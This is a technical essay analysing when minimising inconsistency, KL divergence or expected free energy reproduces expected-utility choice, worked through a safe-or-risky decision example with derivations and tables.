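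The derivations of Bayesian and variational inference are better justified, because treating an observation as fixed and a belief as adjustable is a reasonable description of inference that one can defend without knowing which formula will result. The paper also suggests interpreting β as the effective number of independent reports that support a statement. Where a designer can count or estimate such reports, evidence could show that the weights are wrong.

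An observer scoring an existing agent should use the agent's own weights. Suppose two agents each consult an almanac and a radio forecast. The first gets a probability of 0.5 from the almanac and 0.9 from the radio, and the second gets the reverse. If both treat the almanac as beyond doubt and give the radio a weight of 1, their inconsistencies are 0.511 and 0.368 respectively. If they treat the radio as beyond doubt and give the almanac a weight of 1, the order reverses. The observer could learn something about the weights by watching how each agent settles the conflict. An agent that arrives at 0.75 behaves as if it weighted the sources equally, but this reveals only the ratio of the weights, so the size of its inconsistency remains unknown.

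## When minimising inconsistency picks the act with the highest expected utility

The kind of graph that represents an agent's beliefs can also include its utilities and acts. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* builds such a graph and proves that, under certain conditions, the least inconsistent act has the highest expected utility. The agent must treat its beliefs as unrevisable and be able to change only its act. With other weights, or when the agent can change more than its act, minimising inconsistency leads to optimism and, in one case, to a preference for choosing at random.

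### A graph for a decision

The graph has variables for the act A, the state of the world S, the outcome O and its utility U. The belief p(S) gives the probability of each state, the model τ(O | S, A) gives the probability of each outcome given the state and the act, and the function u gives each outcome's utility. In the safe-or-risky choice, the state is favourable with probability 0.4. The risky act leads to the best outcome in the favourable state and the worst in the other, while the safe act leads to the middle outcome in both. To examine an act a, one adds the statement that A = a and calculates the inconsistency, which is the smallest weighted divergence that any joint distribution can have from all the statements.

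So far, the inconsistency is zero for every act. The agent can believe without any contradiction that it will take the risky act and probably end up with nothing, because the graph does not yet treat low utilities as worse than high ones. The researchers therefore add a soft constraint. They introduce a yes-or-no variable T, assert that T is true, and make its probability depend on the utility:

b(T is true | u) = k · exp(u)

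T has no other meaning. A bad outcome makes T improbable, so it conflicts with the assertion that T is true. The paper compares the constraint to a part of the agent called "Faith", which disbelieves undesirable outcomes. The agent can't control Faith but has to heed it.

Since no probability can exceed 1, a positive k is possible only if utility has an upper limit, and k can be at most exp(−highest utility). In the example the highest utility is 1, so we can set k to 1/e. T then has a probability of 1 after the best outcome, 0.607 after the middle one and 0.368 after the worst, which gives surprises of 0, 0.5 and 1. Each unit of lost utility adds one nat of conflict. A smaller k would raise the inconsistency of every act by the same amount, so the choice would stay the same.

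### The two extreme cases

Let β_p be the weight of the belief about the state and β_b the weight of the soft constraint. The paper's Proposition 7 covers two extreme cases.

In the first, β_p is infinite and β_b is positive and finite. This means that the agent will not move from its probability of 0.4, though it is still uncertain of the state. The joint distribution must then agree with p(S), so the only conflict left is the average surprise of T, which is 1 minus the expected utility. With β_b = 1, the inconsistency is 0.5 for the safe act and 0.6 for the risky act. The least inconsistent act has the highest expected utility, and the risky act's extra 0.1 of inconsistency is its regret.

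Inconsistency alone is a poor measure of how well an agent chooses. The agent that takes the safe act chooses correctly but has an inconsistency of 0.5 because its prospects are mediocre. Another agent, offered a guaranteed utility of either 0.9 or 0.7, could take the worse option and have an inconsistency of only 0.3. To judge the choice, an observer would have to subtract the inconsistency of the best available act, which leaves the regret multiplied by β_b.

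In the second case, β_p is finite and β_b is infinite. The least inconsistent act is then the one that maximises

maximum over s of the average of u(o) when o follows τ(O | s, a)

This is the risky act, because its utility in the favourable state is 1. The paper describes the rule as choosing the act that can lead to the best possible outcome. More exactly, the rule scores each act by its utility in its best state, averaged over the outcomes possible in that state. It excludes states that have zero probability under p(S).

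An infinite β_b can't be taken quite literally. If no available act is sure to reach the highest utility in some state, the inconsistency may be infinite for all of them, which leaves nothing to compare. The proof avoids this by dividing the inconsistency by β_b and letting β_b grow. (Its last line has a sign error that does not affect the result.)

### Optimism at finite weights

Between the two extremes, both weights are finite. Let r = β_b/β_p, let U(s, a) be the average utility of act a in state s, and keep the outcome model beyond revision. The inconsistency of an act is then

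min over μ of [β_p × KL(μ(S)‖p(S)) − β_b × Σₛ μ(s) · U(s, a)] − β_b × log k

The first term penalises departures from the agent's belief, and the second rewards probability given to good states. To find the minimum, define a new distribution

ν(s) = p(s) · exp(r · U(s, a)) / Z, where Z = Σₛ p(s) · exp(r · U(s, a))

The bracket then equals β_p × [KL(μ‖ν) − log Z], which is lowest when μ = ν. Dropping the constant, the least inconsistent act is the one that maximises

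V(a) = (1/r) · log Σₛ p(s) · exp(r · U(s, a))

As r approaches zero, V approaches expected utility, and as r grows, V approaches the utility of the best state. For the safe act V is 0.5 at every r. For the risky act it is (1/r) · log(0.6 + 0.4eʳ):

| r | V of the risky act | Probability of success in the best compromise | Act chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.412 | 0.424 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 0.461 | 0.524 | Safe |
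| 0.811 | 0.500 | 0.600 | Either |
| 1 | 0.523 | 0.644 | Risky |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.831 | Risky |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.9999 | Risky |

The acts tie when 0.6 + 0.4eʳ = e^(r/2). Writing x for e^(r/2) gives 0.4x² − x + 0.6 = 0, whose solutions are x = 1 and x = 1.5. The choice therefore switches at r = 2 · ln 1.5, or about 0.81. If the two weights are equal, which is the paper's default, the agent takes the wrong act.

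If we read the weights as numbers of independent reports, with ten behind the belief of 0.4 and one behind the soft constraint, r is 0.1 and the agent chooses correctly. When the options are closer in expected utility, the belief needs more weight relative to the constraint. With a 0.49 chance of success instead of 0.4, the choice would switch at r = 0.08, so the belief would need at least 12.5 times the constraint's weight. Once r exceeds about 1,382, the agent even prefers a one-in-a-million chance of utility 1, with utility 0 otherwise, to a certain utility of 0.99.

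This rule is risk-seeking. For small r, V is approximately the expected utility plus r/2 times the variance of the utility across states, so higher variance makes an act more attractive. But *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between two acts with the same expected utility, whatever their variances.

The rule also depends on the scale of the utilities. An agent with r = 0.5 takes the safe act. Doubling all its utilities has the same effect as doubling r to 1, so the agent then takes the risky act, even though the doubled utilities represent the same preferences between lotteries.

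Even so, the agent's choices may look coherent. Maximising V is equivalent to maximising the average of exp(r · U), so when all the uncertainty is about the state, the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with a different utility function. An observer who saw only the choices at r = 1 would conclude that the safe outcome has a utility of 0.378 on a scale from 0 to 1. No trader could exploit the agent through a preference cycle, but the agent is still at fault because it does not maximise the expected value of its actual utility function, U.

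The optimism comes from the shift in the compromise distribution. At r = 1, considering the risky act raises the probability of the favourable state from 0.40 to 0.64, while considering the safe act leaves it at 0.40, because that act has the same utility in both states. Richardson (2024), in *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency*, had derived the same shift for equal weights and any cost function, under the heading "Distortion Due to Inconsistency".

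### Assumptions about outcomes and structure

Proposition 7 mentions only β_p and β_b, but its proof also takes the outcome model τ as given "with high confidence". This matters when the outcome is uncertain even after the state is known. Suppose the risky act is a bet on a ball that someone will draw after the agent chooses. The 0.4 then belongs in τ instead of p(S). If τ and the soft constraint both have the default weight of 1, the minimisation distorts τ as it did the belief. V for the risky act is again 0.523, so the agent takes the wrong act even though its confidence in p(S) is infinite.

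If τ cannot be revised but p(S) can, the choice depends on when the draw happens. At r = 1, the agent accepts the bet if someone has already drawn the ball out of sight, because the result is then part of the state and V is 0.523. It refuses the bet if the draw comes later, because V is then 0.4. The bet has the same expected utility in both cases. Timing makes no difference if p(S) and τ have the same weight, whether finite or infinite.

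The proposition claims to hold for every γ ≥ 0, where γ is the weight of the structural term, yet the proof drops that term without comment. With the paper's default structural weights, this is harmless. The act, the utility and T have no remaining uncertainty once the state and the outcome are known, so the structural term reduces to

(α_p − 1) × H(S) + (α_τ − 1) × H(O | S)

where α_p and α_τ are the structural weights of the belief and the outcome model. If both weights are 1, the term is zero for every act.

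The proposition fails with a different α_τ. Suppose α_τ is 0, β_b is 1, the agent cannot revise p(S) or τ, and the ball is drawn after the choice. The agent then maximises expected utility plus γ times the entropy of the outcome. The risky act's outcome has an entropy of 0.673 and the safe act's has zero entropy, so the agent takes the risky act if γ exceeds about 0.15. If α_τ were above 1, the agent would instead dislike unpredictable outcomes.

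### Changing the act, the preferences or the beliefs

An agent about to take the risky act, with its belief fixed at 0.4, has an inconsistency of 0.6. The paper lists three ways to reduce such an inconsistency: changing the act, the preferences, or the belief about the state.

| What the agent can change | Where the minimisation leads | Remaining inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| The act | It takes the safe act | 0.5 |
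| The preferences | It values every outcome at 1 | 0 |
| The belief about the state | It becomes certain that the risky act will succeed | 0 |
| The act and the belief | It takes the risky act, certain of success | 0 |

Changing the act is usually considered the rational way to reduce inconsistency, but it removes less than the two alternatives. An agent free to choose among all three would have no reason to prefer it. The agent could instead revise the outcome model to convince itself that the safe act leads to the best outcome, or ignore the soft constraint, which would make every act perfectly consistent.

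The expected-utility result therefore requires a control mask that leaves only the act adjustable, as the researchers accept. They compare changing the act to the courage to change some things that the Serenity Prayer asks for, and changing the preferences to the serenity to accept others. They identify the prayer's insight to tell these apart with the choice of control mask, and treat changing the belief as a third option. But minimising inconsistency does not determine which mask to choose, so the principle that beliefs should be based on evidence and not on wishes has to come from elsewhere.

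The researchers do offer an argument against wishful thinking, which is that it may lead to more inconsistency later. This is plausible, but the example shows that it is not enough. Suppose the agent is going to take the risky act, whose real chance of success is 0.4, and can first adopt any belief q in its success. While it holds q firmly, its inconsistency is 1 − q. When the result arrives, a belief with a weight of 1 adds −log q after a success or −log(1 − q) after a failure. The average total is

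(1 − q) − 0.4 × log q − 0.6 × log(1 − q)

The accurate belief, 0.4, gives a total of 1.273. The minimum is 1.151, at q = √0.4, or about 0.63. The possibility of later surprise stops the agent from becoming certain of success, but the agent is still much too optimistic. Repeating the choice for ten rounds with the same belief does not help, because it multiplies both parts of the total by ten. If the agent saw ten results for each choice, the belief that minimises the total would fall to 0.42.

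The calculation also assumes that the agent predicts its later surprise with the accurate belief. An agent that has already persuaded itself will use its new belief instead, and one that is certain of success expects no surprise. Moreover, each step of the algorithm reduces the inconsistency that the agent is attending to now, without calculating later inconsistency. A designer who wants to rule out wishful thinking has to either add foresight and give later evidence enough weight, or deny the agent control over its beliefs when it chooses an act. The researchers choose the second option, and present the example as a reason to restrict control even when computation is unlimited.

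### Does the theorem assume what it proves?

Suppose the soft constraint instead gave T probability k · exp(u²), with k still 1/e. The average surprise would then be 0.75 for the safe act and 0.6 for the risky act, so the risky act would be less inconsistent, even with infinite confidence in p(S). In general, a constraint of the form k · exp(f(u)) makes the agent maximise the expected value of f(u), whatever f is. The laws of probability give no reason to choose one f over another.

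The theorem recovers expected utility because the logarithm in the definition of surprise cancels the exponential in the constraint. This leaves the utility itself, which the definition of incompatibility then averages over the joint distribution. The same construction lets inconsistency reproduce any loss function, and here the loss is the highest utility minus the actual utility.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from preferences, whereas Proposition 7 starts with the utility function without explaining where its numbers come from. The proposition gives no reason to believe that rational agents maximise expected utility, because a different constraint would make a different rule look consistent.

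One could defend the exponential form by appealing to additivity. Suppose an agent faces two unrelated matters whose utilities add, and the conflict from both should be the sum of the conflicts from each. Surprises add when probabilities multiply, so the constraint must turn sums of utilities into products of probabilities. Apart from the constant k, the only continuous functions that do this are exponentials, exp(cu), where the factor c has the same effect as the weight β_b. This excludes exp(u²). But a critic of expected utility could reject the premise that utilities and conflicts add in this way, so the argument mostly shifts the disagreement to that premise.

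The theorem is more useful as a way to express belief and choice in one unit, so that an agent's failure to act on its beliefs counts towards the same total as a conflict between two forecasts. It also makes the conditions for expected-utility choice explicit, and we can calculate how the agent behaves when one of them fails.

The paper ends with the hope that systems built on this method could be safer, since their behaviour would come from resolving conflicts among explicit, adjustable beliefs "rather than rigidly pursuing a fixed goal". Proposition 7 gives little support to that contrast, because an agent that controls only its act and holds its beliefs firmly behaves exactly like one that pursues the fixed goal u. Explicit beliefs and utilities might still make the system easier to inspect.

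### When the act is evidence about the state

In the paper's graph, p(S) is the same for every act. Suppose instead that the agent has noticed that it takes the risky act half the time, and that the state is favourable on 70% of those occasions but on only 10% of the others. The overall frequency is still 40%. If we replace p(S) with the conditional belief p(S | A), and don't allow that belief to be revised, the inconsistency of an act depends on its expected utility given that the agent takes it. This is 0.7 for the risky act and 0.5 for the safe act, so minimising inconsistency picks the risky act.

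Whether this is a mistake depends on the reason for the pattern. If taking the risky act helps to bring about the favourable state, 0.7 is the right figure. But if a hidden cause produces both the favourable state and the agent's inclination to take risks, deliberately taking the risky act doesn't make the state more likely, and the act's chance of success is 0.4. Philosophers disagree about such cases because evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the probabilities conditional on taking it, whereas causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about.

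Adding A = a to the graph is conditioning, which is also how Richardson handles observations. Representing an intervention would also require removing any statement that treats the act as a sign of its causes, leaving only the statements about its effects. In the paper's graph, conditioning and intervening give the same answer because the graph contains no belief about why the agent acts as it does. Proposition 7 therefore does not favour either decision theory.

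If the act does influence the state, the proposition can still apply, because the modeller can restrict S to facts that the act cannot affect and put the influence into τ. But the agent cannot hold both p(S) and the conflicting p(S | A) beyond revision. Fixing either act would then require the favourable state to have two different probabilities, and both acts would be infinitely inconsistent.

Beliefs about the act cause another difficulty. An act adds its surprise to the inconsistency, just as an observation does in Richardson's account, so if an agent forecasts its own behaviour, the acts it expects less add more inconsistency. Suppose the agent expects to take the risky act with probability 0.9 and gives this forecast a weight of 1, while p(S) still cannot be revised. The forecast adds 0.105 to the inconsistency of the risky act and 2.303 to that of the safe act, for totals of 0.705 and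 2.803, so the agent takes the risky act because it expected to. It would take the safe act only if it gave the risky act a probability below about 0.525. The agent chooses by expected utility alone only if it has no forecast of its own act, or one that gives every act the same probability.

### Randomised choices

Proposition 7 compares definite acts one at a time. The paper's algorithm changes parameters gradually, so it would need a continuous range of random policies to move from one act to another. With γ = 0, the paper's usual setting, including these random policies changes the result.

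Suppose the agent's policy is a statement in the graph that gives the risky act a probability of x, and that this statement, p(S) and τ cannot be revised. The joint distribution must match the probabilities of the acts and of the states, but without the structural term nothing requires acts and states to be independent. At x = 0.4, the distribution that minimises inconsistency can therefore have the agent take the risky act exactly when the state is favourable. This would give an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and an inconsistency of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe act. The agent can't see the state, so its real expected utility from this policy is only 0.46. Starting from either definite act, the algorithm would lower the inconsistency at every step until it reached this mixture.

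The structural term can prevent this. With its default weights, it equals the mutual information between the act and the state, which is zero when the two are independent. But with β_b = 1, always taking the safe act is the least inconsistent policy only when γ is at least 1.23. Below that, the agent randomises because its model represents it as having knowledge it lacks.

### Cautious rules

Maximin, a standard rule for cautious agents, selects the act whose worst result is best. In the example, it selects the safe act because it guarantees 0.5, while the risky act may yield nothing. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* suggests that maximin and the related minimax rule might also fit the framework, but does not show how.

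No positive, finite weights on p(S) and the soft constraint can produce maximin in the graph above. The act and the joint distribution are both chosen to lower the same total, so probability always shifts towards the states in which the act does well. V is therefore never below the expected utility. The agent can't be cautious about utility itself, though it can still be cautious about money or goods if its utility rises more slowly as it gains more of them.

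A cautious rule would need the distribution to move against the agent. If an opponent could shift the belief under the same penalty as before, with r = 1, the probability of success would fall from 0.40 to 0.20 and the value of the risky act from 0.4 to 0.29. As r grew, that value would approach zero, the act's worst result, and the rule would become maximin. The researchers note that such rules look like two-player games, so they expect to need two alternating settings of attention and control. Their version of generative adversarial networks, also a two-player game, already required negative weights.

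## Goals written as probability distributions

The soft constraint in the previous section turned the utility of each outcome into the probability of an extra variable, T. A simpler approach turns the utilities into probabilities of the outcomes themselves, producing a goal distribution, g, that gives more probability to outcomes the agent wants more. The agent can compare g with the outcomes it predicts from each act and choose the act that fits best. Whether it then maximises expected utility depends on how it measures the fit.

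### Cross-entropy and expected utility

For a utility function u and a positive number λ, the usual goal distribution is

g(o) = exp(u(o)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σₒ exp(u(o)/λ)

In the safe-or-risky choice with λ = 1, this gives the best outcome a probability of 0.507, the middle one 0.307 and the worst 0.186. With λ = 0.1, the best outcome has a probability of 0.993.

The cross-entropy of an act's predicted outcomes against g is the average surprise of someone who expects g. Since log g(o) = u(o)/λ − log Z,

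cross-entropy(a) = log Z − EU(a)/λ

The first term is the same for every act, so the act with the lowest cross-entropy has the highest expected utility for any value of λ. With λ = 1, log Z is 1.680, and the cross-entropy is 1.180 for the safe act and 1.280 for the risky act.

The translation also works in reverse, because λ log g can serve as a utility function. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is surprising under this distribution, so the creature puts on a coat. If the agent makes several observations, Levine adds up log g over them, so this version covers only utilities that depend on observations and add up over time.

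### What the identity adds

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, presents the same identity in terms of codes in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code for g describes each outcome in about −log₂ g(o) bits, so outcomes with high utility have short descriptions. The cross-entropy is then the average description length. With λ = 1, this is 1.70 bits for the safe act and 1.85 for the risky act. In Wentworth's example, the code is suited to a world that probably contains a house, so turning a pile of lumber into a house shortens the world's description.

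The identity gives no new reason to maximise expected utility because, like Proposition 7, it assumes the utilities and the exponential form. It is also neutral between evidential and causal decision theory, because Wentworth allows the forecast to come from either conditioning or intervening. He expects that someone could find coherence theorems based purely on information theory, but does not prove one.

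He also suggests that the identity gives utilities a meaning, since they describe a world the agent is trying to bring about. Commenting on Wentworth's post, localdeity objects that description length may have little to do with what is at stake. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and an agent dislikes a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so complete success shortens the description by less than half a bit. Wentworth accepts this result, because an agent with such a large target does not need to change much.

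The reader then imagines ten heavy rocks in a wall with ten rows of ten pigeonholes. Filling the top row narrows down the arrangement as much as filling the bottom row, but it takes more work. Wentworth replies that the energy could have served other goals, so a description of the whole world would account for its use. This is fair, but it means bits measure only how specific a goal is. They reflect effort or value only if the modeller includes these in the description or in g.

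Another difficulty is that a goal distribution may not exist. If an agent's utility is the number of paperclips and that number has no limit, exp(u/λ) has an infinite sum, so no Z can turn it into probabilities. Wentworth skips the division by Z and considers only differences in description length, which remain finite. This preserves the agent's choices, but g is then not a probability distribution, and no agent could make the world's probabilities match it.

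### Matching the goal distribution

Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the predicted outcomes and their KL divergence from g. An expected-utility maximiser therefore has two ways to improve its score: making outcomes more predictable and bringing them closer to g. If the agent minimises only the KL divergence, it no longer benefits from predictability. It chooses the act that maximises

EU(a) + λ × entropy of the outcomes of a

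The entropy term rewards spread-out outcomes and so favours the risky act, as the structural term did in the previous section when α_τ was 0.

| λ | Cross-entropy, safe | Cross-entropy, risky | KL, safe | KL, risky | Act with lower KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.180 | 1.280 | 1.180 | 0.607 | Risky |
| 0.2 | 2.585 | 3.085 | 2.585 | 2.412 | Risky |
| 0.1 | 5.007 | 6.007 | 5.007 | 5.334 | Safe |

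The two criteria agree when λ is below the difference in expected utility divided by the difference in entropy, which here is 0.1/0.673, or about 0.149. If the risky act had a 0.49 chance of success, λ would have to be below about 0.014. No positive λ is low enough for every decision, because two acts can be arbitrarily close in expected utility.

The KL agent's choice, like the softmax policy, depends on the scale of the utilities. At λ = 0.2, doubling the utilities would change its choice from risky to safe. Minimising cross-entropy gives the same choice at any scale.

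If the agent could set the outcome probabilities directly, it would again minimise KL divergence by matching its target, including the probabilities the target gives to failures. At λ = 1, it would bring about the worst outcome 18.6% of the time.

According to Wentworth's post, the criteria agree if the description of the world includes every source of randomness, whether or not the agent's act depends on it. In the safe-or-risky choice, we can record whether the state was favourable even if the agent takes the safe act. Both acts then have an entropy of 0.673. If g treats the two states as equally desirable, the KL divergence is 1.200 for the safe act and 1.300 for the risky act, so the agent takes the safe act. The agent's choice under KL therefore depends on whether the modeller records a fact that makes no difference to the agent's utility.

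### Staying close to a default policy

A KL penalty has a different effect when it applies to the agent's policy instead of its outcomes. Suppose the agent has a default policy π₀ and loses λ units of utility for every nat by which its policy π diverges from the default. It maximises

Σₐ π(a) · EU(a) − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

To find the best policy, define

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(EU(a)/λ) / Z₀, where Z₀ = Σₐ π₀(a) · exp(EU(a)/λ)

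The quantity to maximise then equals λ log Z₀ − λ KL(π‖π\*), which is highest when π = π\*. The policy π\* is a softmax policy weighted by the default. If the default gives the two acts equal probability, π\* is the ordinary softmax policy, which takes the safe act with probability 0.731 at λ = 0.1. If the default takes the risky act 90% of the time, the probability of the safe act is 0.232 at λ = 0.1 and 0.943 at λ = 0.02. An act that has zero probability under the default stays at zero, however good it is.

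Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun use this formula to describe decision-makers with limited resources. The divergence represents the effort of working out a better policy than the default, and λ is the weight given to that effort. On this interpretation, an agent that sometimes takes the worse act accepts some regret because avoiding it would take more effort than it is worth, not because the agent values randomness.

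KL control, a related method in engineering, goes back to Emanuel Todorov, who showed in 2006 that inference can solve a certain class of control problems (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*). In these problems, the agent sets the probabilities of the next state directly, with a penalty for moving them away from how the system would behave without control. This suits a motor that can push harder, with a penalty for the extra effort. In the safe-or-risky choice, however, the agent can only choose an act and cannot improve the risky act's chance of success.

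### Control as inference

Control as inference, a family of methods for planning, starts from the question of which act the agent probably took, given that things went well. The modeller gives each act a prior probability p(a) and adds a yes-or-no variable T whose probability is proportional to exp(u/λ), as in the soft constraint. Assuming that T is true and applying Bayes's rule gives

P(a | T) ∝ p(a) · Σₒ P(o | a) · exp(u(o)/λ)

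If the outcome of every act is certain, the formula gives the softmax policy with p as the default. If outcomes are random, it averages exp(u/λ) instead of u, which produces the risk-seeking rule from the previous section. With equal prior probabilities, the agent chooses the risky act with probability 0.506 at λ = 1 and 0.983 at λ = 0.1. Lowering λ makes this agent more likely to take the risky act, whereas it brought the KL agent back to the safe one.

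As in the previous section, the cause is a shift in the probabilities of the outcomes. Assuming T raises the probability that the risky act succeeds, which Nuijten and colleagues call optimistic inference. This is a correct use of Bayes's rule, since many of the agents that chose at random and then did well had taken the risk and been lucky. But an agent deciding what to do needs to know what will happen if it takes the risk, and it cannot control whether the risk pays off.

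To repair the method, we keep the probability of each outcome given the act fixed at P(o | a) and adjust only the distribution over acts, q(a). The outcome probabilities then cancel out of the variational free energy, leaving

F(q) = KL(q‖p) − (1/λ) · Σₐ q(a) · EU(a) + constant

Multiplying by −λ gives the same objective as the default-policy penalty, so the minimum is again the softmax policy. At λ = 0.1, the probability of the risky act falls from 0.983 to 0.269.

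The agent still chooses at random, because F rewards random acts. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes a correction that cancels this reward by adding the entropy of the act back to F. With equal prior probabilities, the agent then always takes the act with the highest expected utility. Nuijten and colleagues credit Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues with a full analysis of the problem in 2024, including an entropy correction that turns inference into maximising expected reward. Inference therefore reproduces expected-utility choice only if the modeller removes both the freedom to revise the dynamics and the reward for random acts.

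### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, developed largely by Karl Friston, that describes both perception and action as minimising quantities built from surprise. For perception, the quantity is the variational free energy. For action, it is the expected free energy, which Levine writes as

G(π) = Σₜ average of [−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

where xₜ is the observation at step t and zₜ is the hidden state. The first term is the cross-entropy of the predicted observations against the goal distribution. A comment by Matt MacDermott points out that this is exactly the quantity in Wentworth's post. Minimising it alone maximises expected utility.

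The second term, I, is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation. It measures how much the agent expects to learn, and equals the average KL divergence of the agent's posterior belief from its prior. A higher I lowers G, so the agent values information for its own sake.

Researchers often rearrange the same quantity into two other terms:

G = KL(predicted observations‖g) + average entropy of the observation given the state

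The first term, risk, is the divergence from the goal. The second, ambiguity, is how noisy the observations are once the state is known. Some versions put the goal on states instead of observations. Nuijten and colleagues also subtract a third term, novelty, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about the fixed parameters of its model, such as how often a slot machine pays out.

In the safe-or-risky choice, the result depends on the source of the uncertainty. The hidden state may already determine whether the risky act will succeed, so that taking the act reveals the state. Alternatively, success may be pure noise that reveals nothing. With λ = 1, the scores are:

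| Criterion | Safe act | Risky act, success depends on hidden state | Risky act, success is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.180 | 1.280 | 1.280 |
| KL divergence | 1.180 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Expected free energy | 1.180 | 0.607 | 1.280 |

If success depends on the hidden state, the agent takes the risky act and gives up 0.1 of expected utility for 0.673 nats of information. It has no later decision in which to use that information.

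Minimising expected free energy (G) is equivalent to maximising expected utility when the information term is the same for every policy. This condition can fail even when the agent observes the state directly, because the information term is then the entropy of the predicted states, which can differ between policies. In that case, G equals the KL divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones, so minimising it also favours spread-out outcomes.

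An expected-utility maximiser also seeks information, but only if it could improve a later choice. Suppose the agent can first use the test from the section on inference, which is right with probability 0.8. It would then take the risky act after a positive result and the safe one after a negative result. This raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6, so the test is worth 0.1. The test also provides 0.186 nats of information about the state, and in expected free energy, each nat counts as λ units of utility. An agent that minimises expected free energy and looks only one step ahead would give up as much as 0.186 units of utility for the test at λ = 1, but only 0.019 at λ = 0.1. It would give up just as much for an equally informative test of something irrelevant to its choice.

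Levine observes that the information term is a substitute for planning that requires less computation. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, similarly finds that expected free energy approximates the reward-optimal policy by accounting for the value of information. The quality of the approximation in a given problem depends partly on λ.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (2026) presents the fixed weight on information as an advantage. Other methods that reward information need its weight tuned for each task, whereas expected free energy sets the weight to 1 because both terms are in nats. But this fixes the weight only once g is given, and a designer who starts from losses in money or lives must still choose λ to construct g. Halving λ halves the value of information relative to those losses.

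### Planning several steps ahead

Friston and other proponents of active inference have studied when it maximises reward. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues construct g from rewards in the same way and let λ approach zero. They prove that the sequence of acts with the lowest expected free energy then has the highest expected reward of any fixed sequence. The information and entropy terms only break ties. The proofs assume that the agent knows the dynamics and the rewards and infers exactly.

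But a fixed sequence can be worse than a policy that responds to what happens. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard active inference scheme guarantees the best act when planning one step ahead, but not further ahead. It scores every sequence in advance and combines the scores of all sequences that begin with the same act. Suppose the test in the example reduces utility by 0.01. The sequence "test, then safe" has an expected utility of 0.49 and "test, then risky" has 0.39. Both are below the 0.5 from taking the safe act immediately, so the standard scheme skips the test when λ is close to zero, although testing and then acting on the result would give 0.59.

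A recursive version, sophisticated inference, solves this problem. It works backwards from the last decision, working out at each step what the agent would do after each possible observation. In the limit as λ approaches zero, this is backward induction, the standard method for finding optimal policies, and it gives the best act over any finite number of steps. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the published algorithm generally uses approximate inference to save computation, so its performance in practice depends on how good the approximation is. Nuijten and colleagues also report that policies did better than fixed plans in experiments with random transitions.

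These results show that active inference can reproduce expected-utility choice, but only in a limit that removes what distinguishes it. Da Costa and colleagues do not regard maximising reward as the only standard, citing evidence that people also explore and keep their options open, even when told to maximise reward. People could be doing this because they value information itself, but Da Costa and colleagues note that exploring also tends to increase reward later.

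### The origin of the information term

Proponents have often justified expected free energy by arguing that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to go on minimising it, and must therefore choose policies with low expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that this argument assumes that expected free energy is the free energy of the future. They compare it with what they consider the natural extension of variational free energy:

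free energy of the future = average of [log q(z | x) − log g(x, z)]

expected free energy = average of [log q(z) − log g(x, z)]

Here g(x, z) is a version of the agent's model that favours the observations it wants. The first formula uses the agent's belief after the observation, as variational free energy does, while the second uses its belief before. The two formulas differ by exactly the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is present "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy.

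They add that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because one can write it as a term for reaching the goal plus a penalty for gaining information. Whether the penalty has a net effect depends on how the goal enters the model. If g(x, z) = g(x) · q(z | x), the form they use to derive the information term, the free energy of the future equals the cross-entropy against g. An agent that minimises it then maximises expected utility, with no reward or penalty for information as such.

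Millidge and colleagues propose instead to minimise the KL divergence between the futures the agent predicts and those it desires. This keeps the information term and, unlike expected free energy, reduces to variational free energy once the agent has made the observation. But it also adds a term that rewards observations that are unpredictable even when the state is known. With g(x, z) in the form above, this objective is the KL divergence in the table, so at λ = 1 the agent takes the risky act even when success is pure noise. Millidge and colleagues count the extra term as another source of exploration, but in this case the agent has nothing to learn by exploring.

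Researchers still disagree about this. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) still describes expected free energy as the variational free energy that the agent expects to incur. Wei writes that the most widely accepted justification for expected free energy is still its intuitive appeal and its resemblance to variational free energy. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that expected free energy supports optimal behaviour in the senses of both decision theory and experimental design. But the same act is not always optimal in both senses. In the safe-or-risky choice, the safe act has the higher expected utility, while the risky act is the better experiment.

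Nuijten and colleagues try to close the gap by changing the agent's model instead of the objective. They add terms called epistemic priors, one of which favours plans that lead to a wide spread of states. Minimising variational free energy in the enlarged model then minimises the average expected free energy plus a penalty for departing from the original model. This brings perception and planning under one objective, but the priors depend on the beliefs the agent is computing, and the researchers chose them because they produce the information terms. Like the derivations that express any loss function as inconsistency, the result shows that the objective can be written in this form but doesn't explain why an agent should have it.

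*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) criticises this approach for building the drive for information into the agent's model with a fixed weight. It instead proposes a constraint on information that can switch off when not needed. It also argues that desired outcomes should not count as prior knowledge, whereas *Active inference and artificial reasoning* treats them as prior beliefs.

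### The dark-room objection

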